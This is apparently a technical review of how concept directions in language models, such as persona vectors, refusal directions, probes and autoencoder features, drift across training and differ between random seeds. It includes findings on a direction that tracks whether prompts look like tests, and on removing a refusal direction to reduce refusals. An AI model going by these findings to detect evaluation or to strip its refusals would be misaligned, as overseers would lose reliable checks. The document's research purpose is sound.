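PolyPythias used a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls from its peak $\alpha_{\max}$ along half of a cosine wave after the warm-up. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the formula for this fall as

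$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right),$$

where $T_w$ is the last step of the warm-up and $T$ is the last step of training. With a warm-up of about 2,000 steps and 143,000 steps in total, the rate is still about 99% of its peak at step 10,000. It is halfway to its minimum at about step 72,500.

Van der Wal and colleagues note that the angles roughly followed the learning-rate schedule, peaking around step 2,000, at the end of the warm-up, and then decreasing until the end of training. The plateau until step 10,000 also falls in a period when the learning rate barely changed. On MultiBERTs, however, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the angles didn't strictly follow the learning rate, so it probably doesn't fully explain them.

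The correlation can't separate the effect of a falling learning rate from the effect of having less left to learn, because the two usually happen together. Training at a constant rate would separate them. Apertus comes close, as *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists it among recent models that spend most of their training at a constant rate. Its persona vectors still became gradually more like the final ones, but this doesn't show whether drift slowed, because directions that drifted at a constant speed would also do so.

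The first six Apertus checkpoints are the most useful for this question because they are evenly spaced, 210 billion tokens apart. If the angles between neighbouring checkpoints shrink across these six while the learning rate is constant, neither checkpoint spacing nor a falling learning rate can explain the change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the vectors' path as more oscillating in Apertus than in OLMo-3. This would happen if the directions stayed near a stable value but large updates kept moving them away from it.

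Some evidence of such hovering comes from the weights themselves. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) tracked the singular values of language models' weight matrices during training. At a constant learning rate, their distribution oscillated around a fixed level, and under cosine decay the oscillations gradually shrank. This evidence is indirect because a matrix can rotate without changing its singular values, so concept directions could keep moving even if the singular values settled.

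Developers often lower the learning rate to stabilise a model. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, it falls linearly to zero during mid-training, a shorter stage after the main pretraining, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). The last OLMo-3 checkpoints in the persona study also come from mid-training. If OLMo-3 followed a similar schedule, its final persona vectors would agree partly because the updates were very small.

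A direction that has stopped moving for this reason may be easier to move later. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of SmolLM3-3B and measured the principal angles between each model's representations before and after fine-tuning. The angles were constant across checkpoints until the point in pretraining when the developers began to lower the learning rate, then rose sharply. The paper's explanation is that lowering the rate lets the model move into a sharper region, where small changes to the weights have larger effects on its output. A probe may therefore not work after fine-tuning, even if its direction drifted little at the end of pretraining.

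### Changes after pretraining

In the finished OLMo-3 models, most of the change after pretraining came during the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses). Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied a direction that separates prompts describing a test from prompts describing ordinary use. They measured it in the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation (training on which of two responses is better), and in the final reasoning model.

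| Models compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, base and any later stage | 0.72 | 44° |
| 32B, base and any later stage | 0.83 | 34° |
| Any two stages after the base, either size | at least 0.998 | under 4° |

The direction came from just 16 pairs of prompts, and using the same pairs at every stage pushes the cosine between similar models towards 1. The near-perfect agreement after fine-tuning shows that these pairs produced almost the same difference in activations at each stage, but a direction computed from new prompts might agree less well.

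The drop between the base model and the later stages may also have more than one cause. Heidari and colleagues formatted each prompt with the markers that chat models use to separate speakers, then took the activations at the last token. A base model has had little or no training with these markers, so some of the 34 to 44 degrees could come from the unfamiliar format rather than a change in how the model represents being tested.

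Refusal directions also change early and then stabilise. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), the base OLMo model rarely refused harmful requests, and removing the estimated refusal direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them, and its refusal direction was already closely aligned with the final model's. However, removing the direction reduced refusals much more at later stages, so its effect on the model's behaviour kept growing after its orientation had largely stopped changing.

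Persona vectors from the base OLMo-3 model still steered all the later versions, but preference optimisation greatly weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic ones. A developer who monitors only the angle of a direction could miss this kind of change.

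## Can a rotation bring the directions of two seeds into agreement?

A rotation can bring the activations of two seeds much closer together, but there is less evidence that it does the same for individual concept directions. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann fitted rotations between Pythia-70M seeds, and a tool built for one seed could then reconstruct the activations of the others. Other measurements in the paper suggest that the seeds differ by more than a rotation. McCann didn't test whether a rotated concept direction works on another Pythia seed, and the closest tests of that used models that differ in more than their seed.

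### Moving an autoencoder between seeds

The tool was a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder decides how strongly each feature in its dictionary fires, and its decoder adds up the features in those proportions:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot (a - b) + c_i), \qquad \hat{a} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $\hat a$ the reconstruction. The autoencoder reads feature $i$ along the direction $e_i$ and writes it along $d_i$. The offsets $b$ and $c_i$ are learned. The autoencoder has eight features for each of Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, or 4,096 reading directions in total. Moving it to another seed without retraining is like moving that many probes at once.

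McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|a - \hat a\|^2}{\sum \|a - \bar a\|^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. If the reconstructions had nothing to do with the activations but varied just as much around the same average, the squared errors would be twice the variance and the score would be −1.

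The experiment used the final checkpoints of nine seeds and seven points in the residual stream, from the input of the first layer to the output of the last. McCann trained an autoencoder on seed 1 at each point and applied it unchanged to the other eight seeds. The average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the points. It was negative from the output of the third layer onwards, where predicting the average activation would have been better than using the autoencoder.

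McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation between the two seeds' activations on the same text and rotated the second seed's activations before passing them to the autoencoder. The scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99, and were lowest at the input of the first layer, where the activations vary along few dimensions. A rotation also raised the scores in the small bracket-tracking model. Across five seeds that shared no weights, they ranged from −1.53 to −0.58 before the rotation and from 0.965 to 0.987 after it.

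Overfitting is unlikely to explain the improvement on Pythia, because the batch of 65,536 tokens has 128 per dimension. But the fit used centred activations, so part of the gain may come from removing a difference between the seeds' average activations. The paper has no control that corrects only the average.

### From a distance to an average cosine

McCann summarised each rotation $R$ by its distance from the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged. This distance, $\|R - I\|_F$, averaged 31.99 between seeds and was 16.81 between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of seed 1.

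These distances are hard to interpret, but they convert easily to cosines. Since $R^\top R = I$ and the trace of $I$ is $d$,

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(R^\top R) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R) + \mathrm{tr}(I) = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

Each diagonal entry of $R$ is the dot product of one axis with its rotated copy. Both have length 1, so the entry is the cosine between them, and the average over all the axes is

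$$\text{mean axis cosine} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(R)}{d} = 1 - \frac{\|R - I\|_F^2}{2d}.$$

The trace is the same for any set of perpendicular axes, so the trace divided by $d$ is also the expected cosine between a randomly chosen direction and its rotated copy. For $d = 512$, a distance of 31.99 gives an expected cosine of about 0.0006, and a distance of 16.81 gives 0.72.

| | Two seeds, step 143,000 | One run, steps 3,000 and 143,000 |
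|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 8 pairs at 7 points | 1 pair at layer 3 |
| Explained variance, no rotation | −2.11 to 0.75 | −0.86 |
| Explained variance, after rotation | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Distance of rotation from identity | 31.99 | 16.81 |
| Mean axis cosine | 0.0006 | 0.72 |

In raw coordinates, the axes differed much more between seeds than between checkpoints of the same run. The two checkpoints' axes were 44 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.72), while the seeds' axes were essentially perpendicular. This supports the MultiBERTs result and extends it to a longer stretch of training. The published MultiBERTs angles within a run cover only neighbouring checkpoints, whereas the two checkpoints here span all but the first 2% of training.

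Because the within-run figure of 16.81 is about half of 32, the paper concludes that drift accounts for about 50% of the volume of possible rotations that differences between seeds cover. But half the distance doesn't mean half the volume. A circle with half the radius has only a quarter of the area, and the difference is much larger for rotations of a 512-dimensional space, which have 130,816 adjustable numbers instead of two. The trace of a random rotation averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1, whereas the trace of the within-run rotation is about 371, so practically no random rotation is that close to the identity. The mean cosine avoids this problem and describes what happens to a typical direction.

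The within-run figure of 0.72 comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer of one seed. McCann (2026) calls this comparison "the most dubious part of the experiment" in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post summarising the paper. Testing whether the figure is typical would require more seeds, layers and checkpoints.

After rotation, the order may reverse, with checkpoints differing more than seeds. The autoencoder scored 0.85 or more when moved between finished seeds but only 0.73 when moved between the early and late checkpoints of one run. Training doesn't explain all of that shortfall, because the autoencoder scored only 0.907 on its own checkpoint. Still, the result suggests that two finished seeds differ mainly in their axes, while an early and a late checkpoint also differ in what they represent. This evidence comes from the same single pair of checkpoints, and the score is a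 weak test.

### Is the relative rotation random?

McCann claims that independently trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation. This combines the claim that the axes are randomly related with the claim that nothing else differs.

Apart from the distance of about 32, the main evidence that $R$ is random comes from its eigenvalues, which give the angles by which the rotation turns different planes. Their distribution matched the one for uniformly random rotations almost perfectly. But some very regular matrices would give both results. For example, a matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place, with the last becoming the first, has evenly spread eigenvalues and a distance of exactly 32 from the identity. McCann's separate comparison with the nearest relabelling of the coordinates counts against this kind of explanation.

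Even a perfectly random $R$ wouldn't show that two seeds represent the same things, because the Procrustes formula always returns an orthogonal matrix, and that matrix would also look random for two models with nothing in common. The eigenvalue test therefore supports the prediction about the axes from the relabelling argument, but not the claim that a rotation is enough to match the representations.

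A more sensitive test found a small departure from randomness. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched each unit (stored coordinate) of one model with the most strongly correlated unit of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The paper repeated the test after randomly rotating one model's axes, which would make no difference if the original axes were already randomly related.

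Across 12 pairs of models, each including Pythia-160M, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes gave a higher correlation in every pair. For two Pythia-160M seeds, the correlation was 0.30 with the original axes, and a random rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs.

Models trained from different seeds evidently develop some units that respond to similar text, as one might expect if Adam makes the stored axes special. Raw cosines still aren't useful, because the matching units can be in different positions. Because of these matches, "uniformly random" is only approximately right, and single units carry slightly more shared information than arbitrary directions do.

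### Does anything remain after the rotation?

High explained variance after a rotation shows that the autoencoder can reconstruct the rotated activations, but not that each one matches seed 1's activation for the same token. McCann tested the bracket-tracking model's autoencoder on random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These vectors represent no text, yet the autoencoder explained between 0.94 and 0.98 of their variance. For rotated activations from another seed, it explained between 0.976 and 0.990.

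An autoencoder can therefore get most of its score from activations that only have the right variance in each direction. The paper reports no such control for Pythia, so it's unclear how much of the 0.85 to 0.99 score depends on individual activations matching. A more direct test would measure how well one seed's rotated activations predict the other seed's, token by token.

McCann's comparison of feature firing comes closer to this. It passed the same text through two seeds and used seed 1's autoencoder on both, then correlated how strongly each feature fired across tokens. If the seeds differed only by a rotation, the autoencoder would receive identical inputs after alignment and every correlation would be 1. Instead, the average correlation at different points in the network was:

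| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, average correlation | 0.01–0.08 | 0.25–0.44 |
| Pythia-70M, features with correlation above 0.5 | 0–8% | 15–51% |
| Bracket-tracking model, average correlation | 0.03–0.51 | 0.27–0.74 |

The rotation clearly helped, but a correlation of 0.44 means that one seed's firing predicts only about 19% of the variance in the other's. McCann calls the remaining difference a small residual, which seems too generous. But feature firing may exaggerate the difference. A feature fires only when its input passes a threshold, so a modest error in an activation can switch it on or off. An ordinary linear probe computes its score without a threshold, so it might transfer better.

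Some of the mismatch may come from the fitted rotation, because the data barely constrain it in dimensions where the activations hardly vary. In McCann's comparison of steps 30,000 and 58,000 in one run of the bracket-tracking model, the autoencoder scored 0.90 to 0.95 across checkpoints without any rotation, so the activations had changed little. Yet at the input embedding, the fitted rotation was at a distance of 10.4 from the identity, compared with about 11.3 for a completely random rotation at the model's width of 64. The mean cosine between each axis and its rotated version was only 0.16.

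The distance is probably large because the embeddings use few dimensions. The model has nine meaningful tokens and six fixed dimensions for position, so its embeddings can vary in at most about 15 of the 64 dimensions. In the others, any rotation fits equally well, and the formula returns an arbitrary one. A rotation that left ten axes unchanged and turned the other 54 at random would have a distance of about 10.4, which is what McCann measured. A poorly determined rotation therefore explains the large distance without any drift, although McCann interprets it as drift concentrated at the input.

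Pythia's activations probably use more dimensions than this, but very unevenly. Poorly determined axes pull the mean cosine towards zero, so 0.72 may understate how stable the high-variance directions were within the run. A mean over all axes is also weak evidence of how far any particular concept direction turned, which could be much more or less than the average. Weighting each axis by its share of the variance, or measuring the concept directions themselves, would be more informative.

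### Why did the dictionaries match?

McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and compared their dictionaries without rotation. The cosine between each feature's decoder direction and its best match in the other dictionary averaged 0.91 to 0.93. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5. McCann concludes that the decoders agree even though the encoders read from rotated axes.

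This is hard to reconcile with the rotation result. Suppose the second seed's activations are exactly the first seed's after a rotation, $a' = Ra$. Ignoring the offset,

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a' \approx \sum_i f_i\, (R d_i),$$

so the decoder directions have to rotate along with the activations. If $R$ is random, $d_i$ and $Rd_i$ will be nearly perpendicular. At width 512, even the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16.

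A shared initialisation would explain the high cosines. If every autoencoder started from the same random weights, their decoder directions would have been identical before training and would still be similar if training moved them only a little. With eight features per dimension, directions close to their random starting points could still reconstruct activations reasonably well once the encoder had learned to use them. The training data were also only 65,536 tokens per seed, whereas Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia-160M autoencoders on 8 billion.

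This explanation is an inference, because the paper doesn't report whether the autoencoders shared their initial weights. The released training code should show whether they did. Retraining the autoencoders from different initial weights would also test the explanation. If it is right, the cosines would fall to near their chance level.

Every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same random seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They concluded that the shared seed had probably contributed to another group's finding that features matched well between neighbouring layers. When they trained two autoencoders on the same Pythia-160M model from different initial weights, only 42% of features matched under a stricter test that compared both encoder and decoder directions.

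Autoencoders of the type McCann used tend to be more stable when refitted to the same model. But that stability can't explain a match between two models with unrelated axes, because the two autoencoders learn from different activations. The high dictionary cosines should therefore not count as evidence that Pythia seeds share features. The reconstruction results don't have this problem, since they use only seed 1's autoencoder.

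### Steering was tested only before rotation

On Pythia-70M, McCann computed three difference-of-means vectors at layer 3 of seed 1, using 20 sentences per class. They represented sentiment, the size of numbers, and a preference between names. McCann added each vector to the other seeds without rotating it and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

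$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This is zero if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same and positive otherwise. The vectors changed the other seeds' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed seed 1's, which McCann calls "inverted" transfer.

The results show only that the vectors disturbed the other seeds more. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of a change in output, not its direction, so it can't show whether a vector for positive sentiment makes another seed more negative. The name suggests such a reversed sign, and both the paper's discussion and McCann's post describe one. If the relative axes are random, a sentiment vector from one seed should be nearly perpendicular to another seed's sentiment direction, so on average it would push sentiment neither way.

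The bracket-tracking model doesn't show a clear reversal either. In its "inverted" case, a vector lowered accuracy on the other seeds by 0.183 but had no effect on its own seed at the same strength, so the effects didn't have opposite signs.

McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it on another seed, and the paper describes this prediction as qualitatively confirmed. Its evidence is that unrotated vectors failed, which is consistent with the prediction but doesn't show that rotation helps. The post lists an improvement from rotation among the results still to be checked. A proper test would rotate the sentiment vector, add it to another seed, and measure whether the text becomes more positive. It should also include a random vector of the same length as a control, because a change in output could come from disruption rather than steering.

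### Alignment between models that differ in more than their seed

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rotated activations from one model work in another. They used the Goldfish models, small decoders each trained on text in one language. For each of 36 language pairs, they ran about 5,000 translated sentences through both models, fitted a rotation on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the rest. The nearest vector in the other model to a rotated sentence vector belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

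The rotation reduced the average squared error between the two models' vectors from 2.258 to 0.689. An affine map, which can also stretch, shear and shift the space, reduced it further, to 0.439. However, an affine map can lower the error by shrinking dimensions it can't predict, even if the models don't differ by any stretching. The affine map was also worse than the rotation at finding translations, with an accuracy of 81.4%.

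Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the receiving model could use the rotated activations. In one example, the German model read a sentence asking for the capital of one country. The researchers replaced its activations at the country's name with rotated activations from the English model, which had read about a different country. They counted a success if the second country's capital became more likely:

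| Source of the replacement | Success rate across five languages |
|---|---|
| The receiving model itself | 76–98% |
| The English model, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random vectors with matched mean and covariance | about 50% |
| The English model, not rotated | below 50% |

This is stronger evidence than a reconstruction score, because random vectors with the right covariance did no better than chance. The researchers had fitted the rotation on vectors for whole sentences, and it still worked for a single word in a different task. But for each language they reported results from the starting layer that best separated the rotation from the controls, which may somewhat overstate the success rates.

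The Goldfish models differ in language, training data and vocabulary. PolyPythias seeds of one size differ in far fewer ways, so a rotation between them should work at least as well. This is an extrapolation, because no two models in the study differed only in their seed. The experiment also moved whole activations, which could carry enough information to change an answer even if some individual concept directions didn't match.

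In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) mapped the features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B to models from other families, including Llama 3.1 8B. They compared five ways of fitting the map on 500,000 text sequences, and orthogonal Procrustes performed best both for finding related features and for steering. The text was ordinary web-scale data rather than examples of each concept, so the fitting procedure didn't guarantee that any chosen concept would align.

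*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) similarly found that a linear map could transfer steering vectors between models, including vectors for concepts not used to fit the map. Both studies show that steering after alignment is possible. They are encouraging but indirect evidence that it would work between seeds, and a general linear map has more freedom than a rotation.

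The closest work to a comparison of Pythia seeds compares models of different sizes. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned affine maps between models of the same family trained on the same data. They trained probes on Pythia-70M and applied them, without retraining, to Pythia-160M activations mapped into the smaller model's space. Averaged over eight classification tasks, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160M. This suggests that a learned affine map can preserve the information a probe uses, even between models of different widths, but it doesn't show that a rotation would be enough.

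Steering was less consistent. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that made Gemma 2 2B reply in a particular language and mapped them to the 9B model. Some worked about as well as the larger model's own vectors and others hardly worked at all. Vectors for more common languages worked better. Autoencoder features that responded to sentence structure usually transferred well, while those that responded to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly.

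Part of that split may come from model size, because a larger model can represent distinctions that a smaller one can't. Two models of the same size trained from different seeds should have this problem less often. But the results show that a good average can hide concepts that fail to transfer, so a comparison of rotated directions between seeds needs to report each concept separately.

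## Are late-training directions more reproducible across seeds than early ones?

In raw coordinates, late-training directions are no more reproducible across seeds than early ones. Directions from different MultiBERTs seeds were more than 80 degrees apart at every step. The symmetry argument predicts this, because it holds after any number of training steps.

It is unknown whether late directions agree better after a rotation, because no published study appears to have aligned seeds at many checkpoints and then compared their concept directions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured subspace angles only within runs, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports rotations between Pythia seeds only for finished models. Researchers have tracked how similar the seeds' overall activations, ignoring rotations, and outputs are during training. The activation results are mixed. The outputs of different seeds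 agree early, when the models have learned little more than word frequencies, then diverge as the models begin to use context. In the larger models, the outputs slowly become more alike again.

### Aligned activations during training

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, worked mainly with image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks from different seeds, fitted a Procrustes rotation between them after each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), and correlated one network's rotated activations with the other's. Most of the alignment appeared within the first epoch, well before accuracy peaked. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, one epoch was just over 1% of training. They found the same pattern when they compared partly trained networks with fully trained ones, so the early agreement wasn't just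 a temporary stage that both networks passed through together.

The same test on Pythia-160M seeds covered all 154 checkpoints. Alignment between seeds peaked after 8 to 10 billion training tokens (roughly steps 4,000 to 5,000, or 3% of the way through training). It then levelled off or declined slightly through the end of training, although the models kept getting better at predicting text.

Some of the early alignment between seeds requires no learning. An untrained language model gives each word its own random vector, so any two seeds will place sentences that share many words close together. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the rapid convergence mainly to shared input statistics, architecture and early training dynamics, rather than to the networks reaching the same final solution.

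A flat alignment score could also hide changes in particular concepts. Suppose the best rotation $R$ leaves a remainder $E$, so that the second model's activations are $Y = XR + E$. The difference-of-means directions of the two models are then related by

$$v_2 = R^\top v_1 + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the average remainder on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones. If the remainder has nothing to do with sentiment, $\delta$ is zero and the sentiment directions match perfectly, however large the remainder is. But, as with CKA, the models could disagree completely about a low-variance concept with little effect on the score. The sentiment directions of two seeds could therefore move together or apart after step 5,000 while the overall alignment stayed the same.

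Another measure gave a different trend for models of the same size. For each of the five PolyPythias sizes, de Varda and colleagues compared one pair of seeds at 29 checkpoints. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how similar a model's representations are for every pair of sentences, then compares those similarities between the two models. Like CKA, it ignores rotations. In the 160M and 410M models, the similarity between seeds increased throughout training. In the smaller models, it peaked and then declined.

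At 160M, the Procrustes score stopped rising at about step 5,000, but the RSA score kept rising. The two studies used different sentences and layers, and RSA weights activation dimensions differently from Procrustes. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. The RSA study also compared only one pair of seeds per model size, so its trend could be peculiar to that pair. Running both measures on the same activations from all ten seeds would help resolve the conflict.

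### Why single coordinates match best early on

de Varda and colleagues also matched individual units (stored coordinates) between the two seeds at each checkpoint. In the four larger sizes, the correlation between matched units peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then dropped and only partly recovered. In the 14M model it rose quickly and stayed level. The curves had the same shape when the researchers first rotated one model's axes at random, and when they searched for the rotation that gave the best matches.

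The apparent strong agreement early in training may only show that early activations are simple. If the activations of both models varied along a single shared line, every unit would be a multiple of the same quantity, so any unit in one model would match any unit in the other perfectly, however the axes were rotated. As the models learn more distinctions, each unit mixes many of them, and close matches become rare even if both models have learned the same distinctions. Randomly rotated units also matched best early on, which supports this explanation because the shared positions of the original axes can't account for those matches.

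Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on ordinary text, with and without first training it on symbolic data such as logical derivations. In all versions, the activations first spread over more dimensions and later became concentrated in fewer. If PolyPythias models do the same, matching would get harder and then slightly easier, which is what de Varda and colleagues observed. Low-dimensional activations are also easier to align with a rotation, so low dimensionality may also explain the early peak in the Procrustes score.

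The original axes became slightly more shared across seeds late in training. Matching along them gave a higher average correlation than matching along randomly rotated axes, and this difference grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, with most of the growth after step 30,000.

### Four phases in the outputs

Outputs avoid the problem of axes altogether, because all PolyPythias models assign probabilities to the same list of tokens. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart the seeds' predictions were. For a preceding text $c$, they defined convergence as

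$$\mathrm{conv}(c) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid c)\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of two runs with different seeds. It is zero if the seeds make identical predictions and becomes more negative as they diverge. The researchers averaged it over 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile and found four phases:

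| Phase | Steps | Similarity of predictions | What the models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Give every token about the same probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises steeply | Learn how common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls steeply | Start to use the preceding text |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly, except in the smallest models | Use context increasingly well |

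Each model's predictions improved throughout, including during the phase when the seeds were diverging. This may seem contradictory, since the models were all learning to predict the same text. But two models can both get closer to the truth while moving away from each other. Suppose the next word is A and there are four candidates:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seeds, early | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
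| Seed 1, later | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Seed 2, later | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both seeds now give A a higher probability, which reduces their loss on this word from 2 bits to 1.3. The divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.6 bits because they make different mistakes. They agreed perfectly early in training only because neither had learned to use the context.

For the same reason, the agreement around step 256 is limited evidence about concept directions. A model that predicts from word frequencies alone does not use whether the preceding review was favourable, so it needs no sentiment direction. Two such models can have nearly identical outputs without representing sentiment in the same way, or at all.

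The reconvergence began as in-context learning rose, which Fehlauer and colleagues measured by how much a longer preceding text improved the predictions. They link this rise to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. They suggest that these heads may stabilise training, though the timing alone can't establish that. They also warn that the learning-rate warm-up covers the period of fastest change and may have influenced the phases.

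The phases were broadly similar in a grammar test in which the models chose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The MultiBERTs checkpoints start too late to show the first two phases, but their results were consistent with the last two.

### Model size and type of word

Larger models reconverged faster. In the smallest models (14M), the similarity between different seeds' predictions barely changed after step 2,000 and ended at about its level before training, although the models had become much better at predicting text.

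The researchers used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. At 410M, the seed 3 run is unstable, and it appears in four of the ten possible seed pairs. It would probably make the 410M seeds look less alike, so it is unlikely to explain why larger models reconverged more.

The small models' failure to reconverge may be related to a loss of ability. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every size except 410M, and dropped most in the smallest. They attribute this to saturation, in which a narrow model can't represent all the distinctions that its output layer needs. If models trained from different seeds lose different distinctions, their predictions will keep differing however long they train. Neither paper tests this explanation of the difference between seeds.

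Similarity between seeds also depended on the type of word. Seeds were largely alike on common tokens and on function words, such as determiners and prepositions. They diverged more sharply on nouns, verbs and adjectives after step 256, and remained less alike on them at the end. On rare tokens, seeds were less alike at the end of training than at initialisation. Because function words are also common, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression on these properties together, and it supported the main findings.

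By the end of training, seeds also agreed closely on tokens that were very easy to predict. Among other tokens, difficulty made little difference. Seeds agreed about as much on tokens that the finished model gave a probability of 0.5 as on those it gave less than 0.005.

Because of these differences, an average may be misleading for a particular concept. Sentiment and harmful intent depend heavily on content words, where seeds' predictions differ most, so a part-of-speech direction might become reproducible sooner than directions for those concepts. However, seeds that disagree about which noun comes next may still agree about whether a review is positive, so this hypothesis still needs a direct test.

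### Agreement on multiple-choice answers

van der Wal and colleagues compared each seed's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of seed 0. They used Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Agreement between seeds, corrected for chance, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. With four options and evenly spread answers, chance agreement is 25%, so these values mean the seeds gave the same answer to about 78% of questions at the peak and 63% later.

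Accuracy only began to improve around this peak, so the seeds agreed most when their accuracy was still low. A model that relies on word frequencies will tend to choose the option with the most common words. Since all the seeds have learned the same frequencies, they will choose the same options, right or wrong. The correction for chance doesn't remove this effect, because it accounts for two models both favouring option A in general, but not for a shared rule that picks particular answers.

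The peak in $\kappa$ came at about step 256, after Fehlauer and colleagues' measure had peaked and the seeds' predictions had begun to diverge. The two results are compatible because an answer depends only on which option has the highest probability, and the probabilities can move apart for some time before that option changes.

Accuracy alone doesn't explain the late agreement of 0.5. Suppose two seeds each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, independently of each other, and choose at random among the wrong options otherwise. They would agree on 41% of questions, which gives a $\kappa$ of only 0.22. The real seeds must therefore get the same questions right, or make the same mistakes, more often than chance would produce.

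These answers also allow a comparison between checkpoints and seeds that doesn't depend on the models' axes. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a run's answers agreed with its own final answers at a $\kappa$ of about 0.5. Two finished seeds also agreed at about 0.5. By this measure, the remaining 93% of training changed a model's answers about as much as changing its seed would have. The gap between seeds is therefore much less exceptional in behaviour than in raw coordinates. The comparison is less clean for the 14M and 31M models, because seed 0 was trained on a different version of the Pile.

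### Neurons that match across seeds

Individual neurons can be matched across seeds without fitting a rotation. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied five GPT-2 Small models with different seeds at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of training). They recorded how strongly each neuron fired on 5 million tokens and found the most correlated neuron in another seed. To allow for chance, they subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation was above 0.5.

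| Checkpoint | Universal at threshold 0.4 | Universal at threshold 0.5 | Universal at threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 steps | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 steps | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons rose at every threshold, mostly in the first interval. Over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at the later checkpoints, and over 90% did in the last two layers. If 80% of the neurons that were universal at 100,000 steps were still universal at 200,000, nearly a third of the universal neurons at 200,000 were new.

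The neuron results modestly support late directions being more reproducible, but their first checkpoint is already a quarter of the way through training. In PolyPythias, the outputs had converged and then diverged within the first 1.4% of training, so the neuron results can only be compared with the slow reconvergence that followed, which they fit well.

A universal neuron differs from a shared concept direction. These neurons belong to the layers that read from and write to the residual stream, and each one applies its own non-linear function. Rotating the stream doesn't change when they fire, so the method can compare them without aligning the streams. But each neuron writes to the stream along a vector in its own model's axes. Neurons in two seeds can therefore both fire on words of praise but write perpendicular vectors.

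A sentiment direction usually combines contributions from many neurons. Two seeds could split these contributions among their neurons in entirely different ways and still produce the same total, up to a rotation, so a match rate of 6% does not mean that 94% of concepts differ. The universal neurons could still help check an alignment. If a rotation fitted on ordinary text is right, it should map each universal neuron's writing vector close to its partner's.

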